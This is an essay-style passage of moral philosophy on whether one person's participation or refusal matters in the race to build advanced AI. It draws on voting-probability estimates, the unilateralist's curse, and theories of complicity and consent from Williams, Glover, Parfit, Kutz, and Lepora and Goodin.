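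*What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) gives a more careful estimate for the 2008 election, using state forecasts from a week before the vote. For each state, it multiplies the chance that a candidate would need that state to win by the chance that the state's vote would then be tied. A voter in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire or Colorado had about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election, and the national average was 1 in 60 million. There were about 300 million Americans, so the expected total benefit of an average vote was about five times the benefit per person of the better candidate winning.

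Estimates from other models differ greatly because they depend on how likely each person is assumed to be to vote in favor. Suppose 1,000 other people vote on a proposal, and one more vote matters only if they split 500 to 500. If each of them is equally likely to vote either way, the chance of an exact tie is about 1 in 40. If each has a 55% chance of voting in favor, it falls to about 1 in 6,000.

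The second figure is so low because the model assumes that everyone knows the 55% exactly. If 1,000 independent voters each have a 55% chance of backing one side, the other side has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning. Real voters are less sure how much support each side has. If support could be anything from 40% to 60%, with every level equally likely, the chance of a tie is about 0.005, or 1 in 200.

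In a large electorate, the same assumption produces absurd results. Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, discusses philosopher Jason Brennan's example, in which 122 million people vote and each has a 50.5% chance of supporting the better candidate. Ord's *Casting the Decisive Vote* puts the chance of a decisive vote in this model at roughly 1 in 10^2,659. An event that unlikely should never happen in the lifetime of the universe, but Ord points out that a decisive vote very nearly happened in 1985 in the Australian state of Victoria, where control of the upper house came down to a single vote in one district.

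Ord also gives a lower bound on the chance that one vote is decisive. Suppose *n* other people vote, *n* is even, and the underdog has a probability *p* of winning. Assume also that the possible results have a single most likely value and become steadily less likely further away from it. At least one side of the 50% line doesn't contain this peak, so the probabilities on that side can only rise towards the middle. The *n*/2 possible results on that side have a total probability of at least about *p*, so they average at least about 2*p*/*n*. A tie is in the middle, so it must be at least as likely as that average. With 1,000 other voters and an underdog who has a 10% chance, a single vote has at least about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being decisive.

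Barnett uses a similar argument to defend voting. If the chance of casting a decisive vote is at least one divided by the number of citizens, voting is worthwhile when the average benefit per citizen is more than twice the cost of voting. Parfit's threshold was half the cost. Barnett's is higher because a decisive vote only makes or breaks a tie, which is worth half a victory, and because Barnett assumes a lower chance of casting one. Barnett estimates that a US president who spent tax revenue 5% more efficiently would benefit citizens by an average of $500 each. One vote for that president would then be worth at least $250 to the public.

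The argument is weakest where it assumes that the distribution of likely results has a single peak. In *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker*, Liron and Enoch (2023) imagine an election in which a guru controls 4% of the vote. The leading candidate will get about 52% if the guru stays loyal and about 48% if the guru switches, so a result near 50% is unlikely. A late terrorist attack or a systematic error in the polls could have the same effect. The chance of a tie also depends on where a person votes. In a discussion of his blog post *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), Gelman noted that between 15 and 20 million Californians vote in a presidential election, and that the chance of a tie there is much less than 1 in 20 million.

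Voting therefore shows that a tiny chance can be worth acting on, and that nobody can calculate the chance from the number of participants alone.

### Thresholds and slack

Attempts to influence the AI race may have thresholds, even though most don't involve a vote. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, gives the example of a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Only every 25th purchase leads the butcher to order another crate. A customer who doesn't know how many chickens have been sold therefore has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more deaths, which averages to one death per chicken bought. Kagan thinks the same holds when the threshold is a thousand or a million, because the effect of crossing it grows in proportion as the chance shrinks.

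Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, replies with the case of Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month. Richard always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and a neighbor burns the rest. If sales ever exceeded 18,000, Richard would print 25,000 the next month. By Kagan's reasoning, a customer has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing Richard to print 5,000 more shirts, so each purchase adds one shirt on average. But a customer who knows the sales history can see that there is virtually no chance that sales will total exactly 18,001, so the expected effect of buying a shirt is close to zero. Budolfson argues that real supply chains contain similar slack. If a supermarket sells one steak fewer, it may sell the leftover steak for dog food, and the rancher never notices.

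In *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, Hedden defends a version of Kagan's view. Slack moves thresholds further apart without removing them, and crossing one may then have a larger effect. To show that the expected effect is nearly zero, a critic has to know roughly where the thresholds are and what everyone else will do, not just that slack exists. Hedden adds that consumers may have effects over many years that they don't have in a single year. A rancher who ignores a small loss this year has a little less money to invest next year, and somebody who was about to start a ranch may decide against it.

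Hedden seems right that slack alone doesn't defeat the argument, and Budolfson is right that the average effect is a poor guide for anyone who knows they are far from a threshold. The disagreement is mostly about how much people know. Brennan's voting example is flawed because it assumes people know more than they do, while Kagan's method fails when people know more than it allows for.

### Labs, legislatures and public opinion

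Suppose a frontier lab releases models only on Tuesdays, and one engineer's refusal delays the work by two and a half hours. If the work is equally likely to finish at any time of the week, there is a 1.5% chance that the delay makes the lab miss a Tuesday and release a week later. The average delay to the release is still two and a half hours, as Kagan would expect. But if the team always finishes three days early, or works through the night before a deadline to catch up, the refusal doesn't delay the release at all. Labs probably have a lot of this slack, since they also wait for chips, test results and marketing plans.

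A delay could also change who wins. If two labs will finish within seven months of each other, and every gap in either direction is equally likely, the possible gaps span about 10,000 hours. Delaying one lab by two and a half hours then has a 1 in 4,000 chance of changing the winner, which is thousands of times the chance that one vote decides a presidential election. But this estimate greatly overstates what anyone can achieve by refusing a job, because it ignores the slack and assumes that the leader has no secure lead. A lab that is certain to win by at least a month would still win after a delay of two and a half hours.

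The people who decide whether to release a model have much better odds of changing the outcome. If nine people vote on a release, and the side that looks weaker has a 25% chance of winning, Ord's bound gives each of them at least a 1 in 16 chance of casting the decisive vote. This assumes that the vote is binding. In a lab where the chief executive decides and the other eight only advise, those eight may have no influence.

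A legislature has an official threshold and fairly few voters. With 100 other members and the same 25% chance for the underdog, each member has at least a 1 in 200 chance of deciding a vote on an AI treaty. An adviser with a 1 in 10 chance of changing that member's mind has at least a 1 in 2,000 chance of changing the result. But party leaders often control a block of votes, as the guru does in Liron and Enoch's example. If a party will deliver either 60 votes or 40, the adviser could change the result by persuading the party leader, but almost certainly not by persuading one ordinary member.

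Kagan's reasoning works better than one might expect for public opinion, which has no official threshold. In a country of 200 million adults where politicians learn what people think from a poll of 1,000, someone who changes their mind about AI has a 1 in 200,000 chance of being polled. If they are, their answer changes the result by a tenth of a percentage point. Their average effect on the result is therefore exactly what it would be if the pollster had asked all 200 million. Rounding the result changes this average little, because a change of a tenth of a point has about a one in ten chance of moving the published figure by a whole point. But a senator who ignores 64% support for restricting superintelligence will probably ignore 65% as well, so persuading one neighbor has a very small expected effect, while a journalist who persuades a million readers may push opinion past several of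 the points at which politicians react.

### When the effect may be harmful

All these calculations assume that a person knows which result is better. Liron and Enoch mention in a footnote that a voter who is unsure which candidate is better should be less confident that voting is worthwhile, and that the expected value of the vote may even be negative. In the AI race, uncertainty about which result is better is a much bigger problem than the size of the probabilities.

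The person who can change the chance of catastrophe by one in a billion may not know whether they would raise it or lower it. If they are certain that they would lower it, they save eight lives on average. If there is a 60% chance that they would lower it and a 40% chance that they would raise it by the same amount, the average falls to 1.6 lives. If the chance of lowering it is 50%, the average is zero, and if it is 40%, they cause 1.6 deaths on average. Multiplying the population by a thousand would make the expected benefit of an action that is probably good a thousand times larger, but it wouldn't make the action any more likely to be good.

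The two most common ways of trying to help could each make the outcome better or worse. The first is to slow a lab down. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, an engineer who quits the leading lab makes disaster more likely by shrinking its lead. But slowing the leader also gives governments and hospitals more time to prepare, which the model leaves out.

Safety work can lower the risk of catastrophe while also speeding up AI development. Training models on people's ratings of their answers, for example, makes them better behaved and also easier to sell. Suppose a safety researcher lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, but the same work improves the lab's products and brings advanced AI forward by one day. Whether this is good overall depends on how much a day of preparation would lower the risk. If an extra year would lower it by 10 percentage points, losing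 a day raises it by about 0.027 points, so the researcher has done more harm than good. If a year would lower it by only 1 point, the work still reduces the risk overall. The two effects cancel out if a year would lower the risk by 3.65 points, and reasonable people could defend estimates above or below that.

Philosophers call this kind of uncertainty cluelessness. James Lenman argued in 2000 that people can foresee only a tiny part of the consequences of what they do. A driver who stops for a pedestrian changes when dozens of other people get home, which may change which children they conceive. One of those children's descendants may start a war. If only consequences matter, it is hard to see how anyone could know that stopping was right. Hedden notes that focusing on the long term raises this problem, which is awkward because Hedden's answer to Budolfson relies partly on long-term effects.

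Hilary Greaves has argued that cases like the driver's are less worrying than they look. The driver has no reason to think that stopping is more likely to lead to a war than driving on, so these unforeseeable effects cancel out in expected value, and the pedestrian's safety remains a reason to stop. Cluelessness is harder to escape when there are specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no good way to weigh them. Slowing a lab is such a case because it could help a rival but could also provide extra time, and nothing guarantees that the danger and the benefit are equal.

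Cluelessness isn't a reason to do nothing, because staying in a job or staying at home also has unpredictable effects. It does give people a reason to prefer actions that are good on most views about the race. Protecting a hospital from cyberattacks, for example, helps its patients whether AI arrives early or late and whoever builds it. Cluelessness also gives people a reason to find out more before making an irreversible choice. If a month of talking to people who disagree could raise someone's confidence that an action is good from 55% to 90%, they should usually spend the month, since the action's expected benefit would rise eightfold.

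### Tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs

The third premise also faces a more basic objection. Suppose a stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises in return to use magic to save a billion billion billion lives. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but if there is even a one in a billion billion chance that the promise is true, handing over the wallet saves a billion lives on average. If the victim thinks the chance is lower, the stranger can promise to save more lives. Few people believe that anyone should hand over the wallet, so many conclude that something is wrong with multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous payoffs.

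One remedy is to ignore any possibility that is improbable enough, a policy Barrington (2022) calls "discounting" in *Deontological decision theory*. It easily handles the case of the stranger. It also helps people who believe in absolute duties, because without it, the tiny risk of breaking a duty would rule out almost everything they might do.

Parfit argued against ignoring tiny chances. A nuclear engineer should worry about a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, even if it may be silly to worry about the same chance of killing one person. Small risks also add up. If a reactor has 1,000 parts and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, an engineer who ignores every risk of that size overlooks a total risk of about 1 in 1,000. The same could happen at a frontier lab if 1,000 researchers each dismiss their own contribution to the danger.

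The AI argument differs from the stranger's promise because many experts, including Hubinger, think the catastrophe itself is fairly likely. The tiny probability is the chance that one person makes the difference. The same is true of voting, and most people don't think it's absurd to vote. So a rule of ignoring all tiny chances is a poor reason to reject the argument.

The better objection is that nobody knows how small the chance is. Gelman and colleagues could check their methods against earlier elections, but there are no earlier AI races to learn from. A person who says they can lower the risk by one in a billion has usually chosen that number because it sounds modest. If the true figure is one in a trillion, the expected number of lives saved falls from eight to less than a hundredth of one. It is easy to be wrong by a factor of 1,000 about a number that small, and people who want to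 believe their work is important will tend to overestimate it.

Vast stakes also do little to help someone choose between two ways of influencing the race. If a job in government and a job at a lab could both affect whether eight billion people survive, the stakes are the same for both, and the choice depends on which job changes the odds more, and in which direction. The argument from vast stakes is most useful to someone deciding whether to pay any attention to the race at all.

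### When any one person can act alone

A few people have a much larger chance of changing the outcome because they can do something important without anyone's agreement. For example, a researcher might publish a dangerous method or post a lab's model online for anyone to download. The expected-value argument makes such actions especially attractive, but several people often have the same opportunity, and the action happens if any one of them takes it.

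Suppose ten researchers know a method for making models much more capable, and publishing it would do more harm than good. All ten want what is best for the world, but each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that publication would help. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one publishes. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If *N* people each independently have a probability *p* of error, the chance that at least one acts wrongly is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

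The curse can arise even when nobody is selfish or reckless, because the person with the most optimistic estimate decides for everybody. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who thought that a few rabbits "could do little harm". The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

A similar problem arises when one person can block something good. If ten labs must all agree to a pause that would benefit everyone, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, the pause has a 65% chance of failing.

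The 65% figure assumes that people make mistakes independently. Researchers who went to the same universities and read the same forums will often make the same mistakes. If all ten were always wrong together, the chance of a wrongful publication would be 10%. The real figure for most groups is presumably between the two.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, just enough to cancel out the curse. The simplest of the several ways they suggest is to talk to the others first, since the optimist may have missed something. But this is hard when the others are unknown, or when discussing the method would reveal it.

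Another way is for each person to assume, before acting, that everyone else has considered the same question and decided against it. A careful bidder at an auction reasons similarly, because winning suggests that the others thought the item was worth less. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious people should be when the true values of such projects and the errors in people's estimates both follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If only one person can act, they should do so whenever their estimate is above zero. If two people can act, each should do so only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four people the threshold rises to 1. People can rarely do this calculation in real life, but they can ask why nobody else has acted.

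People can also leave the decision to the group while still disagreeing with it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest following existing laws and customs where these prevent the curse, and holding a majority vote where they don't. Where a vote is impossible, a person can imagine one and act only if they expect most of the others to be in favor. In the example of the ten researchers, letting one arbitrarily chosen researcher decide for the group would reduce the risk of a mistake from 65% to 10%. A majority vote would reduce it to about 1 in 7,000 if their errors are independent, because at least six of them would have to make the same mistake.

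A large group of American microbiologists set a precedent for this approach in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its dangers. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming the research.

It is less clear who should get a vote. Researchers who think a technology is too dangerous may never learn how to build it, so a vote among those who can build it will lean towards going ahead. Bostrom and colleagues also raise the possibility of including everyone the decision would affect. For AI, that could be everyone alive, so a vote among the frontier labs would be a poor substitute.

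The main objection to deferring is that people who defied their colleagues have often turned out to be right. *The Unilateralist's Curse* discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War even though most others with access presumably thought a leak would do harm. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a vote including the public might have favored Ellsberg. They also concede that in societies where people are too obedient, the curse may do some good by offsetting that obedience. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an online forum, defends unilateral action more generally.

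People therefore have more reason to defer to others when little else discourages them from acting. A scientist who would become famous by publishing first has a personal reason to think publication is harmless, and should be especially suspicious of that conclusion if no one else shares it. A lab employee who would lose a job and a fortune by speaking out is instead tempted to stay silent, and if nine colleagues have stayed silent, they may have done so more out of fear than because they thought it was best for everyone.

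## Can taking part be wrong even if it changes nothing?

A chemist may refuse to work on nerve gas without believing that the refusal will save anyone. If another chemist would do the same work, there is little expected-value case for refusing. Several philosophers argue that refusing can still be right, or that whoever accepts the job shares the blame for what the laboratory does. Their different reasons lead to different verdicts on the many people who have some connection with a frontier lab.

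### George and the weapons laboratory

Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, imagines George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such research, but the older man answers that it will continue anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a rival who will pursue the work with more zeal. The older man wants George there partly because this rival alarms him.

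Utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, implies that George should accept, because his family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams thinks this answer is wrong, and objects even more to the idea that it is obvious.

Williams objects to what he calls negative responsibility, the doctrine that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. On that doctrine, George would have to treat the rival's research exactly as he treats his own. Williams holds instead that each person is specially responsible for their own actions, and he links this to integrity. People have integrity in his sense when their actions are fully their own, which means the actions come from the commitments they build their lives around, such as a person, a career or the abolition of chemical weapons. A utilitarian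 George would have to count his opposition to chemical weapons as one satisfaction among millions, and drop it as soon as somebody else's enthusiasm for weapons made the total come out against it.

Williams accepts that other considerations can outweigh integrity. In a companion case, soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers, and their captain offers a visiting botanist, Jim, the chance to shoot one and save the other nineteen. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. Williams thinks Jim should probably accept, but that the decision should be much harder than utilitarians suppose. Jim's refusal wouldn't make Pedro shoot, so Pedro would still be the killer.

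An engineer who is convinced that the AI race is reckless resembles George, but one who believes in the project has no such commitment to betray, so integrity gives them no reason to refuse. The argument therefore explains why some people should stay out of the race, but it doesn't settle whether taking part is wrong for everyone. It is also weaker the more a job resembles Jim's choice. Someone who could clearly prevent many deaths by working at a lab would need a very strong reason to stay away.

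### Harms that people do together

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, Glover (1975) describes 100 armed bandits who raid a village of 100 people and each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. A week later they return with moral doubts. Nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, so this time each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. The bandits eat as much as before and the villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has noticeably harmed anyone.

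Glover concludes that an unnoticeable contribution to a harm isn't zero. If 100 similar acts together cause a noticeable harm, each counts as a hundredth of it. Glover calls this the principle of divisibility and applies it only to harms that come in degrees. It doesn't apply to an election, where one more vote for a candidate who wins easily adds nothing to the victory. The pace of AI development is more like a harm that comes in degrees, since an hour's progress is a small part of a month's. A catastrophe that either happens or doesn't is more like the election.

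Parfit's harmless torturers raise the same problem. As the New Statesman (2025) retells the case, each of 1,000 torturers presses a button that increases the pain of all 1,000 victims by an amount too small to feel. Together, the presses leave every victim in agony. Parfit (1984) concluded in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it does no harm by itself. The principle also covers two gunmen who shoot the same person at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed the victim just as soon, so the gunmen hastened the death together but not individually.

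The same chapter rejects crediting each participant with an equal share of the result. Suppose four people are enough to rescue 100 trapped miners, and a fifth joins them instead of saving ten people elsewhere. By that method, the fifth rescuer gets credit for saving 20 lives, although ten people die because of the decision to join. A researcher who joins a safety team that already has enough people could make the same mistake.

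Parfit later changed his mind about the torturers. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, Parfit (1988) withdrew the appeal to sets of acts and argued that the effects of single acts are enough. Each torturer makes 1,000 people's pain slightly worse, and the total is large even if no victim can feel the change. In a later talk, he compared such pain to the hour hand of a clock, which moves although nobody can see it moving. He also calculated that if a million people each give one extra minute of life to the same million people, each recipient gains about two years.

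The draft supports this change of view with a story about a torturer's nephew, who visits on a holiday and presses the button once. If the machines are already half-way to causing agony, it can hardly matter to the victims whether other torturers or a flash of lightning brought the machines to that point, since the nephew's press adds the same amount of pain either way. So if the press is wrong, the reason isn't that he has joined a group.

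The gunmen are harder to condemn without the appeal to groups. Parfit says that if neither knew about the other, each acted wrongly because he had reason to think he was killing someone. If they agreed beforehand to shoot, each made the other more likely to do so, so the agreement was wrong. But if they made no agreement and each was certain that the other would fire, Parfit could appeal only to their motives. By this reasoning, people who persuade one another to found a lab may be more to blame than someone who joins when it has thousands of employees, even if their work is similar.

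### Helping without making a difference

Most people who join a large campaign would say they want to help, even if they doubt that the result depends on them. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, defends this thinking by arguing that an act can help bring about an outcome even if the outcome would have been the same without it. But some causal contributions don't help, because they are superfluous and make no progress towards the outcome.

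In another of Parfit's cases, many wounded men lie thirsty in a desert, and many people can each pour a pint of water into a cart that will carry it to them. While the cart has room, a person who adds a pint is helping, even if each man gets only one more drop and doesn't notice it. Once the cart is full, another pint just spills. Roughly, Nefsky thinks an act can help only if, at the time, the outcome might still fail to come about partly because too few people contribute.

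The idea applies equally to harm. A frontier model may not work unless someone solves a particular training problem. So a researcher who works on that problem helps build the model, even if a colleague would have found the solution the same week.

Critics can reasonably ask why anyone has a reason to give such help if it will leave nobody better off. The paper *What Is the Point of Helping?* takes its title from that question. People also have more reason to help with a rescue than with a village fête, and more reason to help for a day than for a minute. If the reason to help grows with the benefit a person can expect to bring about, then it seems to depend mostly on expected effects after all.

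### Participation as the basis of blame

In *Complicity*, Kutz (2000) holds that accountability does not depend on effects. As Levine explains in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, people usually assume they are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it and could have controlled whether it happened. But in a large enough group, every member can truthfully deny both, so on this assumption nobody is accountable for what may be a very serious wrong.

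Kutz therefore proposes that people are accountable for what others do whenever they intentionally take part in it, whatever difference they make. This requires a participatory intention, which is an intention to do one's part in something a group does. Kutz discusses a bank robbery in which a guard dies. The driver knew the job was a robbery, but not that the target was a bank. A gun dealer supplied the shotgun without making the required check of the buyer's police record. The driver meant to play a part in a robbery and so is accountable for more than driving. The dealer's carelessness made the robbery possible, but the dealer never meant to take part in a robbery. Whether someone participates in a wrong therefore doesn't depend on whether they were essential to it.

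Other philosophers draw the boundary elsewhere. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, argues that knowing participation is enough for blame, even if it has no causal effect. Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, looks at whether a person's professional role depends on the principles of the organization they work for. Unlike Lawson, the legal philosopher John Gardner, who debated Kutz at Oxford in 2005, held that a person must make a difference to a wrong to be an accomplice to it.

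Cases of useless participation give Gardner's view some support. If an eager volunteer files papers for a criminal gang that throws them away unread, the volunteer's intention is bad, but it seems odd to hold the volunteer accountable for the gang's murders. Kutz's account is much more convincing when everyone does real work and each person is unnecessary only because there are plenty of willing workers, since it would be strange if a gang could make all its members innocent by recruiting more people than it needs.

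### A scale of complicity

People often want to know how much blame someone bears, and a rule that only sorts participants from bystanders doesn't tell them. Chiara Lepora of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières and the philosopher Robert Goodin offer a scale. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, make blame for complicity depend on four things:

- how bad the main wrong is
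- how responsible the contributor is, which depends on whether they acted voluntarily, knew that they were contributing and knew that the act was wrong
- how much they contributed, including how essential the contribution was, how close to the wrong, how easy to reverse, and whether they helped with the planning
- how far they share the wrongdoer's purpose

A person who contributed nothing, or didn't know they were contributing, isn't complicit. Someone who contributes knowingly but under compulsion is complicit but not to blame. Blame is greatest for a willing contributor who knows what is happening, does something essential and wants the wrong to succeed. But Lepora and Goodin don't require a shared purpose, so contributing only for the money reduces the blame without removing it.

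The scale applies to people who contribute to somebody else's wrong. In a 2017 summary of the book, Lepora and Goodin add that people who carry out a wrong together are more than complicit, because each is a co-principal who bears full responsibility for the result. They also hold that complicity can be right when it is the only way to achieve a greater good. For example, an aid agency that gives a warlord supplies to reach starving people contributes to a wrong, but may still be right to do it.

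### Four people and one lab

The table applies these accounts to a researcher who trains frontier models, a safety researcher at the same lab, a cook in its canteen and a paying subscriber. All the verdicts assume that the lab is wrong to build such models now, since otherwise there is no wrongdoing to be complicit in. The rows use, in order, Kutz's test of participation, Lepora and Goodin's scale, Nefsky's idea of helping and the view Parfit took in 1988.

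| | Trains models | Safety researcher | Cook | Paying user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional participation | Accountable | Accountable if the safety work is part of producing models | Only if the cook means to play a part in the project | Probably not |
| Degrees of complicity | Fully responsible, as a co-principal | Complicit, perhaps justifiably | Slightly complicit at most | Slightly complicit at most |
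| Helping | Helps if the model could fail for lack of such work | May help both to build the model and to prevent a disaster | Hardly helps, since staff can eat elsewhere | Helps if the lab could run short of money |
| Effects of single acts | Depends on how much expected harm the work adds | Depends on whether the work lowers the risk overall | Almost no effect | A small expected effect |

The theories disagree most about the researcher who trains models and is easy to replace. Suppose the lab would have filled the post the same week with someone just as good and careful. If only the effects of single acts matter, this researcher has done almost nothing wrong. Kutz holds the researcher accountable for what the lab does, even though someone else would have taken the job. Many people seem to share Kutz's intuition when they think about weapons, and the opposite one when they think about their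 own employer.

The safety researcher doesn't share the purpose of winning the race, but may contribute more to it than many of the engineers. If a lab releases a model only after its safety tests, whoever runs the tests is essential to the release. But a team with the power to stop a release is there partly to restrain the lab. If managers fix the release date before asking for the test results, the team is mostly helping with the launch. Even then, Lepora and Goodin's example of an aid agency shows how someone could be complicit and still be right to stay.

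Whether the cook takes part depends on how one describes the work. Cooking lunch isn't part of training a model, but it is part of running a lab. Lawson's version of the test could include a cook who knows what the lab is building. Pauer-Studer's account seems to favor the cook, whose job would be much the same in a hospital, whereas a capabilities researcher's job exists only because of the lab's goal. Lepora and Goodin can treat the difference as one of degree, which seems the most sensible answer.

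Katz, who writes about whether buyers are complicit in what companies do, doubts that a person joins a group's action by buying something. A user who pays $20 a month to have an AI model check their spelling is pursuing an aim of their own. Katz also points out that if complicity requires a causal contribution, as Lepora and Goodin hold, the worry that one purchase has no effect returns. The average effect of a subscription needn't be zero, since each one brings in money and adds to the evidence of demand that investors look at. A company that buys 50,000 subscriptions has a much larger effect and much less excuse for ignoring it.

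### A risk that nobody agreed to

A separate complaint against the AI race doesn't depend on a catastrophe happening. Some of the people building advanced AI think it has a substantial chance of killing everyone, and almost none of the eight billion people they are endangering have agreed to that risk.

If someone loaded one chamber of a ten-chamber revolver, spun the cylinder and fired at a sleeping stranger, nearly everyone would say that the shooter did something terribly wrong, even if the chamber was empty and the stranger never found out. That 10% risk is roughly the minimum that Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher, assigns to AI over the next decade.

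Parfit's draft explains how an act can be wrong even if it turns out well. Ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, and the rescuers can't tell which. They can close one floodgate that saves all ten if they are in the first shaft, another that saves all ten if they are in the second, or a third that saves nine in either case. The rescuers should close the third, though they know one of the others would save everyone, because picking either of those would save only five on average. People have to act on the evidence they have, so the shooter acted wrongly before anyone knew which chamber would come up. Parfit adds that if people deserve blame at all, luck can't change how much they deserve. A parent who forgets a baby in the bath is equally negligent whether or not the baby drowns.

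This shows that the shooter did wrong, but not that the shooter wronged the sleeper. The shot didn't harm the sleeper in Parfit's sense, because the sleeper's life went on as before. The sleeper's complaint has to be that the shooter gambled with a life that wasn't the shooter's to risk. People who have never heard of frontier AI could make the same complaint against those who build it.

Defenders of AI development can reply that everybody exposes others to risk without asking. Drivers endanger pedestrians who never agreed to it, and a rule requiring everyone's consent would let one person veto a power station or a vaccination campaign. Delay also has victims, since someone who dies waiting for a cure that AI would have found didn't agree to wait. But any one driver poses a tiny risk, under public rules, to people who mostly benefit from roads themselves. These differences suggest that the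 builders of AI owe the public a fair say in how much risk is acceptable, rather than a veto for every person on Earth. (The consent of shareholders is plainly not enough.)

It is harder to say whether one participant wrongs all these people. If a replacement would have created the same risk, a single researcher hasn't put anyone in more danger, and the complaint holds only if people can be accountable for a risk they impose together, as Kutz's account allows. If the researcher raises everyone's chance of death by even one in a billion, no single person has much to complain about, but the expected toll is eight deaths. The researcher's evidence also matters, because Parfit judges people by what they have reason to believe. A researcher with good reason to think the danger is negligible is in a very different position from the shooter, but one who privately puts it at 10% or avoids looking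 at the evidence is not.

### Clean hands

Consequentialists, who judge acts entirely by their results, can argue that refusing is wrong. If George refuses, the keener chemist takes over, the weapons improve faster and George's children go on suffering. Glover calls the attitude behind such refusals the Solzhenitsyn principle, after a line in the novelist's Nobel lecture: lies may come into the world and even dominate it, but not through me. Glover objects that when following this principle makes the overall result worse, people keep their own hands clean while others will probably suffer for it.

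Glover doesn't conclude that every scientist should accept such work. A scientist who refuses is free to do more useful research, may slightly change colleagues' attitudes, and can campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite. One who takes the job in order to work slowly has to pretend every day, and such dishonesty tends to spread to the rest of a person's life. But Glover admits that these side effects may be outweighed for an obscure scientist with a big family and no other prospects, and then a consistent consequentialist has to recommend the job.

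Glover illustrates the accusation of selfishness with a story from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. A wicked old woman once gave an onion to a beggar, and after her death an angel uses it to pull her out of a lake of fire. When other sinners grab hold, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and the onion breaks. Glover doesn't apply this to everyone who refuses. If Jim says that he simply can't bring himself to shoot a villager, he has an admirable trait that is too strong for the occasion. But if he says that he has read Bernard Williams and must preserve his integrity rather than save nineteen lives, Glover thinks he is being selfish, like the old woman.

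Williams replied in a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, that the charge is about motive. Tristan might act out of love for Isolde or out of love for his image as a great lover. Similarly, a refusal is self-indulgent if the person's main concern is with being someone who refuses. But if George turns down the job because of what nerve gas does to people, he is thinking about its victims, not himself. You can't tell people's motive from the words "not through me", since they may say them out of fear, pride or hatred of the weapons. Utilitarians can be self-indulgent too, for example if they abandon someone who depends on them while admiring their own concern for humanity. A person who gives up a great deal by refusing may still be vain, but the sacrifice is some evidence against it.

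Williams also argues that nobody can deeply hate cruelty and still be ready to set that hatred aside whenever doing so would produce a better outcome. If the world is better for having people who hate cruelty this deeply, some people in it will sometimes refuse when a utilitarian would accept. Glover agrees that their character is worth encouraging but thinks it sometimes leads them to the wrong decision.

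The reply shows that many people who refuse aren't acting out of vanity, but refusing from good motives can still have bad results. An engineer who turns down a job at a frontier lab out of concern for the people the lab endangers has, for the same reason, grounds to find out whether those people will be safer with someone else in the job.

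## Does the likelihood that someone worse would build it justify joining the race?

George's older colleague tells him that a keener chemist will get the job if he refuses. Many people at frontier labs give a similar defense for building AI that they consider dangerous. They claim that their work makes the outcome better, because without them somebody more reckless would be ahead. This differs from the appeal to replaceability, which is the claim that their work makes no difference.

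The full argument needs six premises:

1. Somebody will build superintelligence whether or not we do.
2. That developer would be less careful than we would be, or would use the technology for worse ends.
3. If we join the race, a careful developer is more likely to lead it.
4. A careful developer that leads will spend its lead on safety.
5. Our joining will not speed up the race by enough to cancel the benefit.
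6. We have no better option, such as helping everyone to slow down together.

A company, a country or a single engineer can argue that someone worse would build it if they didn't. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50% if a careful developer leads and spends its lead on safety, and 60% otherwise. A new lab that raises the chance of a careful leader by 30 percentage points would lower the risk by 3 points. If there is only an even chance that the lab would spend its lead on safety as promised, the benefit falls to 1.5 points. If its arrival also brings superintelligence forward by a year, and a year of preparation would have lowered the risk by 2 points, the lab makes a catastrophe more likely. The argument can therefore fail even if most of its premises are roughly right.

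### Will somebody build it anyway?

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, doubts in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that valuable technologies are inevitable. She points out that countries have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of people, although either might make them more competitive and they never explicitly agreed to hold back. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium that was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Progress can be slow even when nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

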